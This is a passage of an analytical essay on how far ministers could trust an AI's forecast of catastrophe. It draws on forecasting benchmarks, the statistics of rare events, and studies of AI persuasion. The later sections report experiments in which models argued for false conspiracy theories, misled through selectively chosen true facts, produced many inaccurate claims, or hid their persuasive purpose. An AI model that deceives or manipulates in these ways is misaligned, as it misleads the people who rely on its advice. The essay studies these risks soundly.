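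Good Judgment thinks the comparison underrates its superforecasters. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, but in 2024 they worked mostly alone and hardly updated. The company also objects to the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Anyone can settle these from a database, and they don't much resemble the questions governments ask. An earlier Good Judgment post quotes a respondent to one of the Institute's surveys who pointed out that, with several AI systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

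Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions in the same season. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the AIs, as Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. On a question with a yes-or-no answer, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson gives the whole series of results in the summer report. The last column below translates each score into the probability that the professionals would have given to something that happened, if the AI team had given it 50%.

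| Contest | AI team's average score | Professionals' forecast where the AI team said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests. Their summer lead of 0.26 points a question had a p-value of 0.935, which is almost no evidence that they were really ahead. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but the last two results have made that claim out of date. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer ranking. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

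AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the first two places in the spring Cup and an AI came third. An AI won for the first time in the summer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict tests, and luck matters a lot over fifty questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but the recent results changed that opinion.

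All of this is good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people when the outcome will be known within months. The ministers could reasonably consult one about next year's elections.

### Forecasting without a market price

On market questions, ForecastBench shows every competitor the market's price from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters saw it too. Dominus calculates that a competitor who submitted that price unchanged would score about 70.9 on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the price. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than a competitor would have by copying it.

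The Institute's own models answered the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than they would have got by answering 50% every time. The leading systems have research tools that these models lack and would probably do better, but ForecastBench has no matching comparison for them.

Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that raises the same doubt. An AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and according to its explanation for one meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market at a little over 90% and the AI, at one point, at less than 90%. Good Judgment takes this as a sign of the superforecasters' superior judgment. But the likelihood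 ratio between forecasts of 100% and 90% on a single decision is only about 1.1, and a forecaster who says 100% whenever the market is at 90% will usually seem to have better judgment than the market.

No heavily traded market covers the end of civilisation, so an AI estimating its probability has no market price to draw on. The closest substitute is experts' published estimates. An AI that repeated the experts' 0.3% would tell the ministers nothing new. If it said 10% instead, it couldn't simply have copied the experts, but it would be relying on unaided forecasting, for which there is the least evidence.

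### Rare events and quiet years

The most direct way to test a forecast is to wait, but waiting reveals very little about rare events. Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years then pass without one. The likelihood ratio of those quiet years is

0.99¹⁰ / 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 / 0.990 ≈ 0.91

Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the first a 48% chance instead of 50%. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to shift the odds by a factor of ten. A catastrophe would immediately shift them tenfold the other way, but by then the information would be of little use.

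The ministers would likewise learn little if they compared the AI's 10% with a rival forecast of 0.3% over the same five years and no catastrophe occurred. The likelihood ratio would be 0.90 divided by 0.997, or about 0.90, which is only weak evidence against the AI's forecast.

The usual scores help little with this problem. If the true risk is 1% a year, a forecaster who says 0.1% can expect a Brier penalty only 0.00008 larger than one who says 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute described superforecasters as leading the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, a gap about 200 times as large. An AI could therefore match the superforecasters' Brier score while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare danger.

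Metaculus's score penalizes such an error much more heavily, but only when the event happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% gains 0.9 points on one who said 1% in each year without a catastrophe, and loses 230 points to them in a year with one. Even if 1% is correct, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, leaving the forecaster who said 0.1% with the better record. Ministers who chose their adviser by past scores on such questions would probably choose the one who underestimated the risk.

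Outcomes become informative when there are many rare events to forecast. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1% on each of 500 unrelated questions, the first expects five of the events to happen and the second expects one at most. If none happened, the odds would shift by a factor of about 90 in favour of the second. Coups, bank failures and disease outbreaks happen often enough across the world for a test like this, and an AI that passed it would have shown that it can tell 1% from 0.1%, at least for events with a history. ForecastBench doesn't yet offer such a test, even though Dominus finds that half its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, because competitors see those prices and can largely rely on them instead of estimating the probabilities themselves.

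The largest body of evidence on calibration concerns crowds of people. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Across 12 subject areas, the forecasts generally matched how often the events happened. Some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias, though, so a good overall record may not extend to warnings of catastrophe.

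A track record is also harder to establish for long-range forecasts. Good Judgment noted early in 2026 that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mostly short-term and rich in data, while longer-range questions that need more judgment were still unresolved. By the time anyone can score a model's five-year forecast, its developer will have replaced that model several times.

### What would happen if the government acted

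The ministers need to know more than the ten per cent figure. Before restricting an industry, they would want to know how far the restriction would reduce the danger. For that they would need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. They might ask for the chance of catastrophe with the restriction and the chance without it.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional forecasts around the end of 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The AIs seemed not to have fully understood the concept. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasting than the best superforecasters. They would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The Institute was preparing a new benchmark, with results due a few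 months later.

The result is second-hand and a year old, so it may no longer describe the best systems. But it shows that skill on one kind of question does not always carry over to a similar-looking kind. The Institute's catastrophe dashboard already includes models' forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, though no one has yet established how good their conditional forecasts are.

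Records of conditional forecasts also grow slowly, because a forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true. If the ministers impose the restriction, nobody will learn whether the AI was right about what would have happened without it.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead them, because governments tend to act when things already look bad. Imagine that AI development is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm. In the alarming case, the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a restriction and 10% with one. In the calm case it is 2% without and 1% with. The restriction therefore halves the danger in both cases. Now suppose that governments would impose it 80% of the time in the alarming case and 10% of the time in the calm one. The correct conditional forecasts are

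P(catastrophe | restriction) = (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 9%

P(catastrophe | no restriction) = (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02) / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates what the restriction would change if everything else stayed the same. A minister who instead compared 9% with 5% would conclude that the restriction was dangerous.

Alexander's experts suggested building one out of many conditional forecasts. In the example above, asking separately about the alarming and the calm case would reveal the benefit immediately. Real decisions involve more factors, and ten factors with two possibilities each produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a panel of people to forecast, but an AI could do it at a higher cost. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

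The Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened. This could show whether AIs understand the difference between a conditional question and a causal one. It would be weaker evidence of whether an AI would think of the right factors for a real catastrophe, because a game has fixed, written rules.

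### How forecasters have done on AI itself

If the catastrophe would come from AI, forecasts of AI progress are the closest thing to a relevant track record, and they have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

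| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
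| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In September OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium problem.

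A single failure at 5% is not damning, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have one about one time in twenty. It is more worrying that nearly all the errors were in the same direction. But they are not separate pieces of evidence, because test scores, revenue and mathematical results all depend on how fast AI improves, and a forecaster who misjudged the pace would get all of them wrong together. Todd's explanation fits this. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

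Forecasters even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two public guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters: Nate Silver's of 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's of one to two. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July 2026, AI and the superforecasters were statistically level. The Forecasting Research Institute had come closest by extrapolating from past scores, projecting parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

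These errors affect how much weight the ministers' warning deserves. If forecasters usually expect AI to advance more slowly than it does, and faster progress brings danger nearer, then low estimates of the danger may also be too low. The AI forecasters seem to make the same error, so a high estimate from one of them would run against its usual error, which is some reason to take the estimate more seriously.

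But Todd also notes that most forecasters, though wrong about what AI could do, correctly expected it to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A catastrophe within five years would require AI to affect the world on an enormous scale, not just score well on tests. The cautious forecasters have so far done well at predicting these wider effects.

It would also be a mistake to move all one's trust to whoever predicted AI progress best. Company leaders do well in Todd's scoring, and the Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. A good record of predicting the speed of AI development is more relevant to that question than a record of predicting elections, but it is still not a record on extinction. Company leaders also have their own interests in what people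 believe about AI's power.

### Superforecasters and experts on extinction

The ministers may find that their human advisers disagree in the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In the main results, which the Institute summarised in July 2023, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closer on nuclear war.

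Each group has a claim to be believed. The superforecasters had shown that they could forecast ordinary questions, but not catastrophes. The experts knew the subject, but Tetlock's early work had found that knowing a subject often does little to make predictions about it more accurate.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, which seemed to favour the lower figure. Researchers call this skill "intersubjective accuracy" and use it as a stand-in for accuracy when the real answer is decades away. It is a reasonable stand-in where the crowd is usually right, but if the crowd is wrong about something new, the people who best predict its opinions may share its mistake.

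In September 2025, after some of the shorter-term questions had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's near-term accuracy. On AI progress, the headline of QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) read "They were all wrong." In Todd's later comparison, which covers different forecasts, AI experts did better than superforecasters. This is a reason to give the experts more weight on what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 6% to the superforecasters' 1%, because someone can be right about the speed of a technology and wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

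Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the matter either. The likelihood ratio would be 0.94 divided by 0.99, or 0.95, so people then would have barely more reason than people had in 2022 to think that the superforecasters were right.

### The case for general skill

Defenders of AI warnings can reply that nobody has a track record on extinction, so demanding one would rule out every adviser. A record on ordinary questions might show a general skill at weighing evidence, which includes finding relevant precedents, noticing what would have to happen first, and staying calm when the news is dramatic. The case for listening to superforecasters on anything new also depends on there being such a general skill.

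Some evidence suggests that a good record on ordinary questions supports a warning of catastrophe. Superforecasters do well on many subjects in which they have no special training. The million-question study found good calibration in most of the 12 areas it covered, though the forecasts came from crowds. Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and proved right. People who resist overreacting to a bank failure may also resist overreacting to a frightening AI demonstration. For AI systems, the best evidence is their strong performance on Metaculus, whose questions range from elections to space and public health.

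De Neufville gives a reason to think that an AI's forecasting skill might extend to more kinds of questions than a person's. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because proper research would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week, and one system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. An AI can therefore base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis.

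The argument works well for Ethiopian elections, but a catastrophe without precedent has no historical frequency for an AI to look up, however fast it reads. The AI could break the catastrophe into steps and find precedents for some of them, such as how often governments lose control of a dangerous technology, but someone would still have to judge whether those precedents apply. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment goes too far when he argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. People also have only the past to learn from, and AI has now solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. However, nobody can yet check a five-year forecast the way mathematicians can check a proof.

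Some habits that make a good general forecaster may do harm when the question is about catastrophe. Metaculus instructs its own AI systems that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for its questions, because about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest ended in no. But the same habit could help explain why skilled forecasters kept underestimating AI, and it would lead them to miss a real catastrophe. An AI that gave catastrophe a 10% chance despite such training would deserve a careful hearing, because it would have departed from its usual caution. It might also have made a kind of mistake that its ordinary questions never revealed. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) warns that "historical competence does not guarantee future reliability".

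The ministers can still make rough use of the record. Suppose that before reading the forecast they think it 50% likely that the AI's skill carries over to catastrophes. They would adopt the AI's number if it does and keep the experts' 0.3% if it doesn't. Averaging the two gives about 5%.

However, the number itself should affect their trust. Perhaps a skilled system would give a figure as high as 10% on only one in twenty questions about catastrophe, while an unskilled one would do so on one in five. Then seeing the 10% should lower their confidence in its skill from 50% to 20%:

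P(skilled | says 10%) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20

Their estimate of the danger becomes 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 0.3%, or about 2.2%. All these inputs are guesses, and ministers who started out more sceptical would end up with a lower estimate. But even after trusting the AI much less because its claim is alarming, these ministers would think a catastrophe about seven times as likely as the experts do.

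## Whether persuasive skill makes an AI's arguments worth less

The AI's 10% estimate came with several hundred pages of reasoning, and the ministers can also question the system directly. Suppose they do so for an hour and are convinced. Their conviction is evidence that the AI is right only if a mistaken AI would have been less likely to convince them. A persuasive enough system might have convinced them whether or not it was right.

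### When being convinced is evidence

Take a claim that a minister thinks 5% likely to be true. An ordinary speaker would convince this minister 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, once the speaker has succeeded,

P(true | convinced) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

A more gifted speaker would succeed 95% of the time with a true claim and 90% of the time with a false one:

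P(true | convinced) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.3%

The gifted speaker is slightly better at defending the truth, but a convincing argument from that speaker is almost no evidence that the claim is true, because the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 instead of 3. In both cases the minister should conclude that the claim is probably false, even though the minister can find nothing wrong with the argument.

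Skill need not have this effect. A speaker who convinced the minister of 95% of true claims and only 10% of false ones would raise the probability to 33%. The argument against persuasive speakers therefore rests on the factual premise that their skill helps them with false claims at least as much as with true ones.

It also assumes that the speaker would have argued the same way whatever the truth. If a speaker usually declines to defend falsehoods, the fact that it is arguing at all counts as evidence, and the two likelihood ratios multiply:

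[P(argues | true) / P(argues | false)] × [P(convinces | argues, true) / P(convinces | argues, false)]

Suppose the gifted speaker would always argue for the claim if it were true, but only one time in five if it were false. The first ratio is then 5, and the minister's probability rises from 5% to about 22%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the speaker's knowledge and honesty rather than the quality of the argument.

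### Learned helplessness and cheap talk

Scott Alexander described his own experience of this problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, until he read the replies to them and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories all seemed proven but contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

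Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. Someone who has it can admit that an argument makes complete sense and still refuse to change their mind. Alexander argues on Bayesian grounds that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true, and the listener should keep the belief they started with.

Reading rival cranks showed him roughly how easily falsehoods convinced him. A reader who is persuaded by five incompatible theories is wrong about at least four of them. Ministers could test themselves similarly before trusting their reaction to an AI's argument that a catastrophe is coming.

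*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed how much a receiver can learn from a well-informed sender with different interests, when the receiver's decision affects them both. Economists call the sender's reports cheap talk when lying carries no penalty and the receiver cannot verify them. The paper showed that the sender will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that talk is more informative when the two sides want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, talk can reveal everything if the two sides have the same interests, and reveals nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

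For example, suppose a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Ministers want precautions that match it, and their adviser always wants precautions 10 points stronger. If each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the precautions it wants and those it gets, the adviser can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 30. Ministers wouldn't believe a more precise report, because they know the adviser would be tempted to exaggerate it.

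This model leaves out eloquence because the receiver understands the sender's motives perfectly. Eloquence is relevant to whether a speaker would have argued the same way if the claim were false. Ministers learn less from a warning by an AI company that profits from alarm than from the same warning by a company that would lose from it.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to the percentages in the formula. The study had 1,242 participants, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about general knowledge, illusions and future events. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The partner was told to argue for the right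 answer on a random half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them.

The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to these rates.

| Persuader | Success with right answers | Success with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | A 5% belief becomes |
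|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 9% |
| Human participant | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 11% |

Claude was more persuasive than people were, by about 3 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 10 when arguing for wrong ones. Agreement with Claude was therefore slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreement with a person.

Even these ratios overstate the persuaders' contribution, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to choose an answer if it was right as if it was wrong. The ratio was 2.1 for people with a human partner and 1.8 for people with Claude, so an outsider would have learned slightly more from the answers of people who had no partner. Partners lowered accuracy because they argued for falsehoods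 half the time, and a partner who always argued for the truth would have raised it.

Forecasts may be harder to judge than the other questions. On general knowledge and illusions, human persuaders succeeded 89.8% of the time when arguing for right answers and 28.2% when arguing for wrong ones, a ratio of 3.2. If forecasts made up a third of the quiz, the overall averages imply that they succeeded about 76% and 50% of the time on forecasts, a ratio of 1.5. This inference is rough and covers only human persuaders, but one would expect a smaller gap when nobody can yet know the answer. Jones and colleagues likewise found that truth gave an AI little advantage with listeners who were unsure.

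Quiz takers did become warier of Claude. Its success in persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Apparently, they doubted the AI more on other questions after catching it in a mistake. The ministers could also look for an AI's mistakes on subjects they know well, though these would be only indirect evidence about its forecasts of catastrophe.

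### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most hopeful evidence about AI persuasion is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in *Science*. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which used evidence to rebut their particular reasons for believing it. On average their belief fell by about a fifth, and the change lasted at least two months. Facts seemed to persuade even people with a reputation for ignoring them.

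Later work extended the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that their chatbots succeeded despite seeming to be AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes tests run within days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, when a model presumably had much less settled evidence to use.

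In all these experiments the AI argued for the accepted facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

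| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the AI was on average about as persuasive when it argued for falsehoods as when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as giving stronger arguments and more new information than the AI that opposed it, and came away trusting AI more. Part of the reason may be that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI promoting the theory flattered their judgment while the other challenged it.

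Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and barely changed the effect of opposing one. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all, and it often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. In the rest, it argued less effectively than without the instruction but still raised belief in the theory, mostly through what Costello and colleagues call paltering, which means choosing true but misleading facts and leaving out the context.

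A fourth frontier model, GPT-5.2, received the same instructions as Claude, Gemini and Grok, which allowed it to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. If GPT-5.2 would nearly always argue for a true claim when asked, then its arguing for a claim would be evidence that the claim was true, with a likelihood ratio of almost 5. However, a model can refuse to defend a false claim only if it can tell that the claim is false. Training data contains a great deal about faked moon landings, but it offers no comparable help in judging whether a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe is false.

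Truth had some advantages even when the models were free to lie. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A large change of mind was therefore better evidence that the AI had argued for the truth than a small one. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by only about 9 after Claude or Grok argued for it. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. That might protect ministers a little, since they have to defend their decisions in public.

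### Persuading by volume

Experiments on political opinions are the best evidence on how AI persuades, but they cannot provide a likelihood ratio because most political opinions are neither true nor false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

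The most effective tactic was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Across tactics, opinions moved further when a model made more checkable claims.

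Those claims were often wrong, and the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to concentrate on facts. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would make about 22 claims in a conversation and that nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in their experiments.

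The errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, its accuracy fell slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. An honest AI could therefore be as persuasive as a careless one, and listeners would have trouble telling them apart.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger human opponents. Their experiments covered 18,978 conversations. The opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. They moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Jones and colleagues also cite a study in which AI influenced political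 opinions as effectively as expert political consultants.

Volume again seems to explain the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place did not make debaters significantly more persuasive. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over those debaters disappeared.

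Listeners hardly noticed when they were getting false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If a minister feels well informed after reading the AI's several hundred pages, that feeling is weak evidence that the pages are accurate.

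Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A government that has time to wait may lose some of its conviction, though this would happen whether its conclusion was sound or mistaken.

These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, but they do not quite refute it. In one of the 2026 experiments, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity did. The difference averaged about 15 pence, too little to be much of a sacrifice. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study did lose money by believing Claude's wrong answers, but the human persuaders had no special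 training.

### Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them

One possible protection is to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this with 5,198 people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It introduced itself to some of them as an AI and to others as a human. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

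Compared with the control group, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. After five weeks, both effects were still about 0.2 points. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no statistically significant difference, either at first (0.00 points) or after five weeks (0.02 points).

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports much the same for written messages, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. The wider evidence is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive. But Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems is rarely a good guide to whether it changes minds.

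People react more to learning what an AI is trying to do than to learning that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim. Without a label, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that it was an AI, as European Union law has required for chatbots since August 2026, it moved them by 13.1 points. Nearly everyone had already realised that they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and its orders to conceal its purpose. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points.

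That group had good reason to be sceptical. A chatbot told to defend a policy would have defended it whatever the facts, so its advocacy was no evidence for the policy. The ministers should likewise want to know whether someone told the AI to argue that a catastrophe was coming, or whether it reached that conclusion when asked an open question.

Short lessons in how AI works can also make people harder to persuade, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. The exercise made them less susceptible to AI persuasion in several realistic situations, but its designers note that protecting people takes discernment as well as resistance.

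If a lesson or a warning cut an AI's rate of persuading people from 90% to 45% for true claims and from 30% to 15% for false ones, the likelihood ratio would still be 3. People would believe fewer falsehoods, but they would also reject more true warnings. None of these experiments on disclosure or training shows that people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Facts the listener can check

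A speaker's persuasive skill is a reason to distrust how convincing an argument feels, but much less of a reason to doubt facts that listeners can confirm for themselves. If the AI reports that a laboratory lost control of a system in March, and an official confirms it with the laboratory's own records, the evidence is as strong as if a clumsy speaker had reported it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* similarly distinguishes cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

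Spot checks can reveal a lot about a long report. If 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, ten claims picked at random would include at least one error 97% of the time:

1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The ministers' staff would have to choose the ten claims themselves, since a system trying to mislead them would offer its best-supported ones. They would also have to consult sources the AI had not written.

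True statements can mislead, as GPT-4o's paltering did. Suppose the AI searches a thousand incident reports and presents the ten most frightening. All ten may be accurate, but the records of a fairly safe industry might contain ten that look just as bad. To weigh the ten as evidence, the ministers need to know how the AI selected them and what the other 990 contain.

The AI's final step is to go from a collection of facts to a probability of 10%, and no one can look up whether that step is right either. The AI's persuasive skill matters most here, because the ministers have little to go on besides the quality of its explanation.

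### Reassurance and refusing to listen

An AI that can talk ministers into believing in a danger can presumably talk them out of it. Suppose that they start at 5% and the gifted speaker argues that there is nothing to fear, with a 95% chance of convincing them if that is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Once convinced, they should still put the danger at

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.7%

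Ministers who dismiss an eloquent warning are therefore back at 5%, not at zero, and 5% may already be enough to justify some precautions.

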